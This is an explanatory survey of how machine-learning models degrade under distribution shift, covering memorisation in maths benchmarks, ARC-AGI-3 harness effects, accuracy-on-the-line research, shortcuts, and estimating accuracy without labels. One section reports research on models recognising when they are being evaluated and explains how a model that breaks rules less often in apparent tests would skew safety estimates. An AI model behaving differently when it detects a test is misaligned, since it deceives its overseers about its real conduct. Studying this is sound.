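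The simple versions give clearer evidence of memorisation, because they should be about as hard as the originals. MATH has a public training part and a separate test part. MetaMath-13B, a model specialised in mathematics, solved 53 of the 164 original problems from the training part but only 12 of their simple versions. From the test part, it solved 6 of the 115 originals and 9 of the simple versions. Most of its apparent ability on the training problems was therefore memorisation. o1-mini's accuracy on the simple versions was practically the same as on the originals in the training part and slightly higher in the test part.

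Even leading models differ widely in how much they degrade. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 changes, mainly to the format and order of the text, to problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 52% for Claude Opus 4.6. Two smaller open-weight models, Qwen3-30B and Nemotron-7B, lost 47% and 53%. A developer who knew only the models' accuracy on the original problems could not have predicted which would fail.

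The type of change matters as well. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven types of change, at increasing strength, to the 100 problems on which *GSM-Symbolic* is based. GPT-4o mini's accuracy collapsed when the prompt included a lot of extra context, while stronger models lost little accuracy under most changes to format and wording.

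Individual examples can exaggerate the problem. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2's success rate on one competition problem fell from 100% to 60% after rephrasing, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on another fell from 60% to 30% when the problem contained typing errors. These problems were chosen to illustrate failures, so the figures show that such failures still happen but not how often.

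### Small models with known training data

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided the problem of undisclosed data by training their own models. They studied chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The models had to transform short strings of letters with two operations. f₁ replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and f₂ moves the first letter to the end. For example, f₁ turns APPLE into NCCYR, and f₂ then turns NCCYR into CCYRN.

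The models got the whole chain right every time on combinations of operations that were in their training data. The researchers then trained models on f₁ applied twice, f₁ followed by f₂, and f₂ followed by f₁, and tested them on f₂ applied twice. Only 0.01% of their chains were completely right, even though the training data included f₂ in both positions. The models wrote the intermediate steps correctly but gave a wrong final answer, apparently because they reverted to a combination from their training data.

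Other models were trained only on f₁ followed by f₂ and tested on the reverse order. They got every answer right and every intermediate step wrong. The order does not affect the answer. With f₂ first, for example, APPLE becomes PPLEA and then still CCYRN. The models could therefore reach the right answer by using the order they were trained on instead of the one they were instructed to use.

Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or removing letters to produce four. However, the models quickly learned to handle unfamiliar combinations when these made up just 0.015% of the examples used for further training.

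Zhao and colleagues also report a score of 0% for models trained only on f₁ and then tested on f₂. This result is much less informative, because nothing in the training data showed what f₂ does, so no learner could have worked out the answer.

The paper supports its argument with a bound on the expected test loss,

R_q(f) ≤ R̂(f) + 2BΔ + B √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ),

where R̂(f) is the training error, B is the largest possible loss, and Δ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which runs from 0 to 1. As printed, the bound can't hold for every trained model, because it applies Hoeffding's margin directly to the training error. A corrected version would still only limit how bad the loss can be. For a combination that never occurs in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is above 2B, which is more than the largest possible loss. The case for the paper's claim therefore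 rests on the experiments.

These experiments show more clearly than any test of a commercial model that a change in distribution caused the failures, because the researchers controlled everything else. It is less clear that large models would fail in the same way. Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, objects that a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small to represent a modern reasoning model. He also argues that transforming letters is mere computation, since it never requires a model to notice that an approach has failed and try another. Finally, he objects that people also reason badly outside their own field, and that the paper doesn't compare the models with people.

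The current version of the paper partly answers the objection about size. It includes models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, and two existing models with 8 and 14 billion parameters that were further trained on the letter tasks. All showed similar trends. But narrow further training can itself make a model less flexible, as it did with the image model CLIP, so we can't tell from these results how a large model would perform without it. Goedecke's point about the task still stands. His comparison with people is relevant to whether "mirage" is a fair word, but not to the finding that performance fell.

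### New games in ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation took the third approach and designed games unlike existing ones. In ARC-AGI-3, a model sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and chooses one action per turn. It gets no instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private. It made the private games harder than the public ones and gave them different mechanics, so that training on the public games would help less.

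Scores depend on how many actions a model needs. If people typically complete a level in h actions and the model needs a, its score for the level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)².

A model that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and levels the model doesn't complete count as 0. A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean the model finished 60% of the games.

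The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6 (as rescored in April). A model would get the same score by completing only the easy first level of about 4 five-level games, at human speed, out of the 55 private games used for this test. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the same games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

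This rise shows that the low scores in March did not reflect a lasting limit of language models, but it doesn't show how much better models became at learning something truly new. Developers had six months to train on the public games and similar ones, so the benchmark's games may now be closer to the models' training distribution. The private games differ from the public ones, so copying can't easily explain the whole rise. But OpenAI has not published Astra's training data, and nobody outside the company knows how much the private games differ from it.

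ARC-AGI-3 also doesn't measure degradation in the sense used for the image models. Doing so would require a nominal score from a second set of games, equally hard but familiar to the model. Even a perfect result would apply only to small games with fixed rules and clear goals. ARC Prize states this limitation and does not claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence.

### One model, two scores on the same day

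ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses and several levels of reasoning effort. A harness is the software that passes a game to a model and returns the model's actions. It also determines how much of the model's earlier work remains available to it. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much the model reasons before each action.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
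|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness is the same for every company's models and keeps only the notes a model writes down. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between turns and summarises long histories. Astra did much better on the adapter with no extra reasoning than on the standard harness at maximum effort.

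OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 13.3% on the public games with the standard harness and 38.3% with the two features switched on. The standard harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages when the history got too long, so the model had to work out the game repeatedly. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available and runs them this way in its own products, so the standard harness was itself a departure from nominal conditions for these models.

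OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra confirm that such settings can greatly affect results. The standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it, so neither score is definitive. A buyer who plans to use those features would care more about the adapter score.

Scores from the adapter and the standard harness can't be compared directly, though. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% on the adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness. On the standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

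A harness can also contain human knowledge of the test. Before the launch, researchers built harnesses around three of the public games. One of these harnesses raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but on a further game the model scored 0% with or without it. *ARC-AGI-3* therefore excludes harnesses designed for the benchmark from its official results. The Provider Adapter, by contrast, uses general features that OpenAI's models also have in ordinary use.

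### Vision-language models and OODBench

Vision-language models take images and text, and can answer questions about a photograph. Their training images come from the web and cover almost every common object, so it is rarely possible to create an OOD test by leaving out a type of object. For *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) instead looked for familiar objects that appear in unusual forms or have little to do with the main subject of a picture, such as a bag at the edge of a street scene.

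The benchmark uses two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, to identify out-of-distribution (OOD) objects. Both models score how well a label matches an image. A model flagged an object as OOD if the object's label got a very low score or if the label of something else scored higher. Objects flagged by only one model went into the easier OOD set, and those flagged by both went into the hard set. People then checked samples of the results. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an image contains a bicycle, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

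| Model | In-distribution set | Easier OOD set | Hard OOD set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 90.7% | 73.0% | 66.8% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 91.7% | 72.4% | 58.5% |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 27 points between the first and last columns, which cut its lead over guessing by almost two thirds, from 42 points to 15. Asking the models to reason step by step raised Gemini's accuracy on the hard set to 73.5% but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary images to 78.1%. These are older models, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

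The term "OOD" needs care here because the evidence for it differs between open and closed models. For open models, Lin and colleagues compared examples chosen by the same rules with the models' training data, and they estimate that the overlap was negligible for 49 of 50 models. The training data of GPT-4o and Gemini are secret, so for these closed models they argue instead that the images are OOD because accuracy fell significantly, by a similar amount to the open models.

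That argument is circular if it is meant to show that closed models degrade on OOD data, because the degradation is its evidence that the data are OOD. The images could simply be harder. A small, half-hidden bag is difficult to recognise whatever a model was trained on, and Lin and colleagues chose the objects because two other models had trouble with them. Choosing the images with different models barely changed the results, so the drop doesn't depend on the quirks of CLIP and BLIP-2, but that check can't separate difficulty from unfamiliarity. Training a model further on such images, as researchers did with LAION-C, and measuring how much of the lost performance it recovers could help separate the two.

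### Tests that a model can recognise

Developers also test how language models behave, for example whether a model refuses dangerous requests or stays within its permissions. Test prompts can differ from real ones in many small ways, such as an unusually tidy scenario or an obvious temptation to break a rule. If a model detects these differences, it may behave differently in tests than in use.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge whether 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 data sets came from tests or real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUC of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing, and the human comparison group reached 0.92. Both people and models were better at spotting tests when the transcripts showed an agent at work.

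The study asked the models directly whether they were being tested, so it shows that they can recognise many tests, but not that they do so unprompted or change their behaviour as a result. If models do behave differently when they recognise a test, adding more test tasks won't correct the error. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2% of real tasks but only 0.2% of tasks that look like tests. With 100,000 such tests, the developer would get a very precise estimate of 0.2%, but the model would still break the rule ten times as often in real use.

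## Does a better nominal score predict a better off-nominal score?

Measuring effective robustness requires a curve that predicts a standard model's off-nominal accuracy from its nominal accuracy. If the curve rises, developers can also use it to choose a model, because the one with the highest nominal accuracy should also have the highest off-nominal accuracy. Researchers have found very precise curves for many shifts, but for others they found no curve or one that slopes downwards.

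### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compares more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. For each shift, it plots every model's accuracy on the OOD test against its accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution. A model that loses no accuracy under the shift lies on the diagonal.

They first put each accuracy a through the probit function, Φ⁻¹(a), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.25 on the new scale, while going from 89% to 99% adds 1.10. (The log-odds used earlier for effective robustness have a similar effect.) The points then often lie close to a straight line,

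Φ⁻¹(a₂) = m Φ⁻¹(a₁) + c,

where a₁ is nominal accuracy and a₂ is OOD accuracy. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in transformed OOD scores that the line accounts for. CIFAR-10 is a set of small pictures in ten classes, and YCB-Objects consists of computer-generated pictures of household objects.

| Training data | OOD test | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected copy | 0.997 | 1,060 |
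| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| FMoW satellite images | Later years | 0.984 | 162 |
| YCB-Objects | Changed lighting and textures | 0.975 | 39 |
| iWildCam, after pretraining on ImageNet | New cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam only | New cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

A line through two of the four ImageNet models whose scores appeared earlier, AlexNet (56.5% on ImageNet and 44.0% on ImageNetV2) and PNASNet (82.9% and 72.2%), has a slope m of 0.94 and an intercept c of −0.31. For the other two models, it predicts ImageNetV2 accuracies of 62.0% for VGG-19 and 66.7% for ResNet-152, and the measured values are 61.9% and 67.0%.

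On the probit scale, the slope is the share of a nominal improvement that carries over, and the intercept shifts every model by the same amount. A model with 50% nominal accuracy has a probit of 0, so it would score Φ(−0.31), or 38%, on ImageNetV2.

The four models lie almost exactly on a line, yet each lost more than 10 points, so a high R² does not mean that the models are robust. If the intercept were −1, the correlation would be just as strong, but PNASNet would fall from 82.9% to 46%. Developers can use the line to choose between models, but it may also show that none of them is good enough.

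Miller and colleagues also varied the settings, the length of training and the amount of training data, using as little as 1% of the CIFAR-10 set. Each change moved models along the line but not off it.

### Why there might be a line

Older theory showed only that the difference between nominal and OOD accuracy can't exceed some distance between the two distributions. If that distance is 0.3, a model with 90% nominal accuracy could have any OOD accuracy from 60% to 100%. This limit is precise only when the two accuracies are nearly equal, so it can't explain why models all lose a large but predictable amount of accuracy.

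Miller and colleagues offer a simple model that can. Two equally common classes form round, normally distributed clouds with spread σ, centred on μ and −μ. A linear classifier with weights w then has an accuracy of

a₁ = Φ( w·μ / (σ‖w‖) ).

The shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α and the spread by γ, and also moves the centres in a random direction. When there are many input dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to w, so this last change has almost no effect. What remains is

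Φ⁻¹(a₂) ≈ (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(a₁),

a line with slope α/γ. If the centres move 30% closer and the spread stays the same, a model with 90% accuracy falls to about 82%, and one with 99% falls to about 95%.

The argument holds only if the shift is unrelated to the models. It fails if an attacker chooses the direction after studying the models, or if some models were trained on other data that contains information about the shift. It also fails if the shift changes the shape of the clouds, which Miller and colleagues tested by adding noise to CIFAR-10 pictures. R² was only 0.44 when the noise was equally strong in every direction, but rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of variation as the pictures. Equally strong noise in every direction can harm one model more than another that is just as accurate on clean pictures, because the two can differ in how much they use directions in which clean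 pictures hardly vary.

### Hospitals with no line, or a falling one

Miller and colleagues found no precise line for Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from several hospitals. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the spread, so random seeds are not the whole cause. Images from one slide resemble each other, so the test set may also contain less independent information than the same number of unrelated images would. When the researchers imitated this with CIFAR-10, filling the test set with altered copies of a few pictures increased the variation in OOD accuracy much more than filling the training set that way.

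Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found a pattern within this scatter. They took ten Camelyon17 networks trained with different seeds, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer for one to ten passes through the training data. In nearly all the networks, more passes slightly raised nominal accuracy and lowered accuracy at the new hospital. They then trained 24 copies of the last layer with a method that pushes them to rely on different features. Across these models, which covered a wider range of accuracies, accuracy at the new hospital clearly rose with nominal accuracy up to a point and then fell.

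Earlier studies could easily have missed this. When Teney and colleagues plotted only the models with ten passes, with all ten networks on one plot, the points formed a vertical band, with similar nominal accuracy but very different OOD accuracy. They also found inverse relations, of varying strength, on four of five other data sets. They say it is hard to estimate how common such relations are.

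Off-nominal accuracy can fall as nominal accuracy rises if even one feature helps on the nominal data and misleads on the off-nominal data. Suppose a classifier must tell cows from camels. The animal's shape gives the right answer for 85% of photographs in both the nominal and off-nominal sets. The background, grass or sand, gives the right answer for 95% of the nominal photographs but only 20% of the off-nominal ones. If a model uses the background for a random share s of photographs and the shape for the rest, its accuracy is (85 + 10s)% on the nominal set and (85 − 65s)% on the off-nominal set. Among models that differ only in s, off-nominal accuracy therefore drops by 6.5 points for each point gained in nominal accuracy. If the models differ instead in how well they recognise shapes, both accuracies rise together.

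### Wrong labels

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that mistakes in the training labels can also reverse the relation. To fit a wrongly labelled picture exactly, a network has to use details that have nothing to do with the class, which the paper calls nuisance features. Each has little influence, so nominal accuracy may barely fall, but a shift that changes many of them at once can greatly reduce off-nominal accuracy. Suppose a model gives a case a score of 1, where any positive score is correct, and the shift lowers the score by 0.01 for each nuisance feature the model uses. The answer is still correct if the model uses 50 such features, but wrong if it uses 200. The paper proved a version of this for linear classifiers, provided the shift tends to push against the model's weights.

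They also trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was correlated with the label. With correct labels, nominal and OOD accuracy rose together. When they added label noise with a probability of 0.5 and trained until the networks fitted every label, the relation became negative. Networks that did not fit every label still showed a positive but weaker relation.

That is far more noise than most developers would accept. In a similar experiment on coloured digits, the relation stayed positive at low noise levels. But collecting more data of the same quality may not help. In a simulation with noisy labels, larger training sets raised nominal accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, because they contained more wrong labels for the model to memorise.

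### Benchmarks that can't expose a shortcut

Researchers have designed many training methods to stop models from relying on shortcuts such as an image's background. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven data sets and found that ordinary training, done carefully, matched the best results. One could conclude from this, and from the many cases where off-nominal scores rise with nominal scores, that shortcuts seldom matter in practice.

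In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) blame the data sets instead. If the background gives the right answer for 90% of the new cow and camel photographs rather than 20%, a model that uses only the background scores 95% on the nominal test and 90% on the new one, beating the shape model's 85% on both. The points form a rising line, and the results don't show that the background model would call a camel on grass a cow. Salaudeen and colleagues call such a benchmark misspecified as a test of whether models rely on shortcuts.

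A benchmark exposes the shortcut only if relying on it reduces OOD accuracy. Salaudeen et al., in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, require the shortcut's correlation with the label to reverse, or become sufficiently weak, in the OOD data. In the example, the background must indicate the correct label in fewer than 85% of the new photographs. The 2025 paper proves that accuracy on the line disappears when a benchmark meets the paper's conditions, and reports that most of the leading data sets still show it.

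The difference matters most when a shortcut can fail in use. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognise collapsed lungs partly from chest tubes, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. If the test images from another hospital also show treated patients, the model will pass, but it may miss untreated patients who still need a diagnosis. The article reports the research team's advice to prefer benchmarks without a strong positive correlation between nominal and off-nominal scores, and to avoid averaging results over data sets.

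The proof does not work in the other direction, so a benchmark without a line may still be a poor test of shortcuts. Camelyon17's scatter, for example, may come partly from too many similar test images. The line may also still be useful for a different question. The FMoW test uses real satellite images from later years, and someone who classifies next year's images may not mind a shortcut that still works, as long as those images change in the same way.

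In a follow-up, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard benchmarks for groups of images on which models with higher nominal accuracy did worse. Some groups made up more than half of the OOD test set. Overall OOD accuracy can still rise with nominal accuracy in such a case. If accuracy falls by 1 point on 60% of the images and rises by 4 points on the other 40%, the average rises by 1 point. A search for such groups will tend to find some by chance, so their existence alone is weak evidence. Their size and the recognisable features their images shared make chance a less likely explanation.

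### What lifted CLIP above the line?

OpenAI's CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, is the best-known case of high effective robustness. Its developers reported in 2021 that it lost much less accuracy under natural shifts than standard ImageNet models with similar nominal accuracy. They tested it "zero-shot", giving it the class names without training it on ImageNet.

CLIP differed from those models in its training data, its use of captions instead of class labels, and its loss function, which rewards matching each picture with its own caption. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested these differences separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They ruled out the captions, the loss function and the size of the training set as the main cause of CLIP's robustness. Changing the source of the training pictures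 from ImageNet to YFCC, a collection from Flickr, affected robustness substantially. They concluded that the training distribution mattered most and that captions mainly make large training sets easier to assemble.

*Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called the cause an open question, and noted that experiments showing the importance of the pretraining data had used models with low accuracy.

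Results from Miller and colleagues also suggest that captions aren't necessary. They tested networks trained on ImageNet's ordinary labels on CIFAR-10 without further training, which is possible because ImageNet includes the ten classes. These networks fell on a separate line, closer to the diagonal than the usual one, while two CLIP models were only slightly above the usual line. Neither group had trained on CIFAR-10, so neither had learned patterns that suited the original test set better than the new one. Networks that were fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 after ImageNet returned to the usual line.

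A broad training distribution could help by teaching a model features that hold in many settings, or simply by containing pictures like those in the test. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) warns that web-scale collections may include the test domains, much as they include blurred pictures like those in ImageNet-C. Fang and colleagues' result fits both explanations, because a new source of pictures changes both their variety and their similarity to the test.

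To separate the two, researchers have to remove the training pictures that resemble the test set and retrain the model. The models do poorly on LAION-C, whose distortions are rare on the web. This is indirect evidence that similarity matters, but it doesn't show how much of CLIP's advantage on natural photographs comes from similar training pictures.

### Other predictors and other kinds of reliability

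Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, tested many alternatives to nominal accuracy as a predictor of off-nominal performance, using measures that need only the original data. One is sharpness, or how much the training loss rises when the parameters change slightly. Another is the input gradient, or how steeply the loss changes with the input, which is closely related to the stability of the trained model. The researchers trained three types of small image network on CIFAR-10 with many different settings, and used each measure to pick one network from each of 26 sets of candidates. They then tested the chosen networks on corrupted or gradually changing images.

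They scored each choice by its normalised regret,

(G_chosen − G_best) / (G_worst − G_best),

where G is training accuracy minus accuracy on the altered pictures. The best choice scores 0 and the worst scores 1.

| Measure used to choose | Mean regret | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, scaled by the size of the parameters | 0.132 | 0.084–0.188 |
| Input gradient | 0.135 | 0.088–0.189 |
| Accuracy on clean validation pictures | 0.178 | 0.111–0.255 |
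| Calibration error on the training data | 0.206 | 0.138–0.283 |
| Random choice | 0.394 | 0.360–0.426 |
| Loss on clean validation pictures | 0.435 | 0.302–0.573 |

Choosing by clean accuracy was clearly better than choosing at random, but the intervals overlap too much to show that choosing by sharpness is better than choosing by clean accuracy. The main comparison also excluded networks that had not fitted their training data closely, using a cut-off the researchers hadn't set in advance.

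Like the absolute drop, the target G can favour a less accurate network, and Nakai and colleagues say their results don't show which network would be most accurate in use. They also found that many measures ranked networks little better than chance when only the learning rate differed, but did better when the difference was in weight decay, a penalty on large parameters.

Even where OOD accuracy rises with accuracy on familiar data, other properties may not. A Stanford team funded by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology tested more than 500 models on photographs of animals, medical images of cancer and satellite images. The team measured accuracy on familiar data, accuracy on slightly different data, the ability to recognise very different data, calibration, and resistance to inputs altered by an attacker. Almost every change to the training improved only one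 of the five. Adding edited copies of the training images, for example, affected accuracy on slightly different data but gave no clear improvement in calibration or in recognising very different data.

Pretraining was the main exception. It slightly lowered accuracy on familiar data but improved the other measures, and it raised the team's combined reliability score by more than 10%. A developer who chose only by nominal accuracy might therefore have rejected the more reliable model.

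More accurate models can be worse at recognising unfamiliar inputs. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 image models and found that this ability improved with nominal accuracy up to about 76%, the level of an ordinary ResNet-50, and then declined. Most of the models below that level had been trained to resist attacks, so that training may partly explain the rise.

### When to choose by the nominal score

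Choosing a model by nominal ranking is reasonable when the candidates were trained on the same data, the expected shift resembles one with a known line, and the candidates differ by more than the scatter around that line. Suppose R² is 0.99 for a group of models whose off-nominal accuracies lie mostly between 63% and 91%. The typical scatter near 80% is then about 1.4 points. A model with a predicted off-nominal lead of 5 points over another will almost certainly be more accurate, but the chance is only about 60% if the predicted lead is half a point.

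Ranking models by nominal score is much less useful for comparing a model trained on local data with a pretrained one such as CLIP, because the relationship between nominal and off-nominal scores may follow a different line for each. The ranking can also mislead a developer who is deciding when to stop training, as the extra training passes on Camelyon17 showed.

Developers can check whether nominal and off-nominal accuracy follow a line by testing perhaps ten models, with widely varying nominal accuracies, on a modest set of labelled off-nominal cases. Without labels, they may be able to use the agreement between models, which also tends to follow a line, according to *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022). They should include cases in which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as collapsed lungs without chest tubes, and plot those separately. If the line rises for the whole set but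 falls for those cases, the model with the best nominal score is probably the one that relies most on the tubes.

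## Can a loss of performance be detected before the correct answers are known?

A deployed model's inputs and outputs are available immediately, but the correct answers may arrive months later or never. A bank, for example, has to wait to see who repays a loan. Developers have looked for ways to estimate accuracy from unlabelled data. The best methods often come within a few percentage points of the true accuracy, but each depends on an assumption about how the new data differ from the training data, which unlabelled data can't confirm.

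### A bound with one term that nobody can measure

The generalisation bounds discussed earlier assume that the distribution stays the same. Shai Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, gave one that allows for a shift. For any classifier f from a family H that sorts inputs into two classes,

R_q(f) ≤ R_p(f) + ½ d(p, q) + λ.

Here R_p(f) and R_q(f) are the errors under the training distribution p and the new distribution q. Two classifiers in H may disagree more often under one distribution than the other, and half of the divergence d is the largest such difference over all pairs in H. The last term, λ, is the best joint error, the lowest value of R_p + R_q that any single classifier in H can reach. If a model errs on 5% of cases from p, half the divergence is 12 percentage points and λ is 3%, its error under q is at most 20%.

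An ordinary test set gives an estimate of R_p. Estimating d requires only unlabelled inputs, although searching through every pair of large networks is infeasible. But λ includes errors under q, so it depends on the correct answers for the new data.

Suppose a spam filter misclassifies 2% of all mail but no newsletters, which make up a fifth of the mail. If the provider then decides that newsletters count as spam, the filter's error rises to 22%. The mail has not changed, so d is 0 and the loss of performance can't be detected from the mail alone. The whole increase is in λ, which is at least 20% because any classifier gets each newsletter wrong either before the decision or after it.

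Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that this difficulty extends beyond any one bound. Perfect knowledge of the training distribution and the new distribution of inputs isn't enough to work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier, unless assumptions about the shift fully determine the new p(y | x).

The earlier spam example shows how much the assumption can matter. The word "prize" occurs in 40% of spam and 4% of other mail, and half of the training mail is spam, so 22% of training messages contain the word. A simple filter flags all messages that contain the word and no others. If the share containing it drops to 7.6% in use, the same unlabelled data could result from label shift or covariate shift. Under label shift, only 10% of mail is now spam, and the filter errs on 9.6% of messages. Under covariate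 shift, the probability of spam is unchanged both for messages with the word and for those without it, and the filter errs on 36%.

### Importance weighting

Developers who are willing to assume covariate shift can reuse their labelled test cases. They give more weight to cases that are more common in the new conditions:

R_q(f) = E_p[ w(x) L(y, f(x)) ], with w(x) = q(x) / p(x),

where E_p is the average over the training distribution.

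Suppose a test set has 950 clear images and 50 foggy ones, and the model will be used in a valley where half of all images show fog. Each clear image gets a weight of 0.5/0.95, or 0.53, and each foggy one a weight of 0.5/0.05, or 10. If the model errs on 19 clear and 11 foggy images, its ordinary test error is 3%, but its weighted error is 12%.

The weighted figure is much less precise, because it depends heavily on 50 images. A common measure of this is the effective sample size,

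n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²,

which is about 190 here instead of 1,000. The 95% margin grows from 1.1 points to 5.8. That is even wider than 190 equally weighted cases would give, since the heavily weighted foggy images are also the ones on which the model is least predictable.

Weighting cannot correct for a condition that is absent from the test set. If the test set has no foggy images, p(x) is 0 for fog, so the weight is infinite and there is no image to apply it to. Garg and colleagues state the requirement formally as a condition that any input possible in the new data must also be possible in the old data.

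For whole images, nobody knows p(x) or q(x), so developers must estimate the weights. Garg and colleagues tested a version that weights cases by the model's confidence. Its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 6.5 percentage points on newly collected ImageNet-style pictures, and by 22 to 32 points when the new data contained unfamiliar kinds of object.

Label shift requires weights of q(y)/p(y), the ratio of each class's frequency in the new data to its frequency in the training data, which can be estimated from the model's outputs. If a model flags 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, and it flags 24% of the patients at a new hospital, then 20% of them are sick. This works only if the model still flags 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones at the new hospital.

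### Confidence and coverage under shift

Classifiers usually give a probability for each possible answer, and the highest probability is the model's confidence. If confidence were always well calibrated, its average over unlabelled cases would equal the model's accuracy on them. Developers can improve calibration on familiar data with temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant chosen on labelled validation cases.

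The correction often fails when the data shift. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues found that calibration got worse as the shift grew, for every method they tested. Temperature scaling did well on familiar data but fell behind other methods under shift. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks worked best under shift, and about five networks gave most of the benefit.

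Newer results also show large gaps between confidence and accuracy. In the 2022 tests, average confidence after temperature scaling differed from accuracy by 12.8 points on FMoW satellite images. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, report a difference of 21.3 points for corrupted images in 100 classes. They also describe the opposite fault in models such as CLIP, whose unscaled scores give nearly the same probability to every class even when the top answer is right.

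Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers that should contain the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Developers take n labelled cases that the model did not train on, and score each by how poorly the model's output fits the correct answer. One such score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to that answer. They then sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off, where α is the permitted miss rate. With 999 cases and an α of 10%, the cut-off is the 900th score. For a new case, the set contains every answer with a score no higher than the cut-off. If the new case comes from the same distribution as the labelled cases, the set is guaranteed to contain the correct answer with a probability of at least 90%.

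That probability, called coverage, is an average over the mix of cases. Suppose the sets contain the correct answer for 91.5% of clear images and 61.5% of foggy ones. With 5% fog, coverage is 90%, but in the valley, with 50% fog, it is 76.5%. Coverage can fall by as much as the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0.45 here, so the guarantee drops from 90% to 45%. Importance weights can restore the 90% guarantee under covariate shift, but only if the developers know the weights and the old cases include every condition in the new data.

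### Counting confident answers

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), a method from Garg and colleagues, uses a model's confidence to estimate its accuracy, even when that confidence is badly calibrated. It starts with labelled validation data. If the model gets 90% of these cases right, developers find the confidence threshold that 90% of the cases exceed, say 0.62. They then count how many unlabelled cases from the new conditions exceed the same threshold. If 78% do, the estimated accuracy is 78%.

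Some answers above the confidence threshold are wrong and some below it are right, but the estimate is accurate if these two groups stay equal in size. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, of the estimates from a version of ATC that measures confidence by how concentrated the probabilities are.

| New data | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| Newly collected ImageNet-style pictures | 6.0 | 0.8 |
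| ImageNet pictures with artificial corruption | 8.5 | 4.9 |
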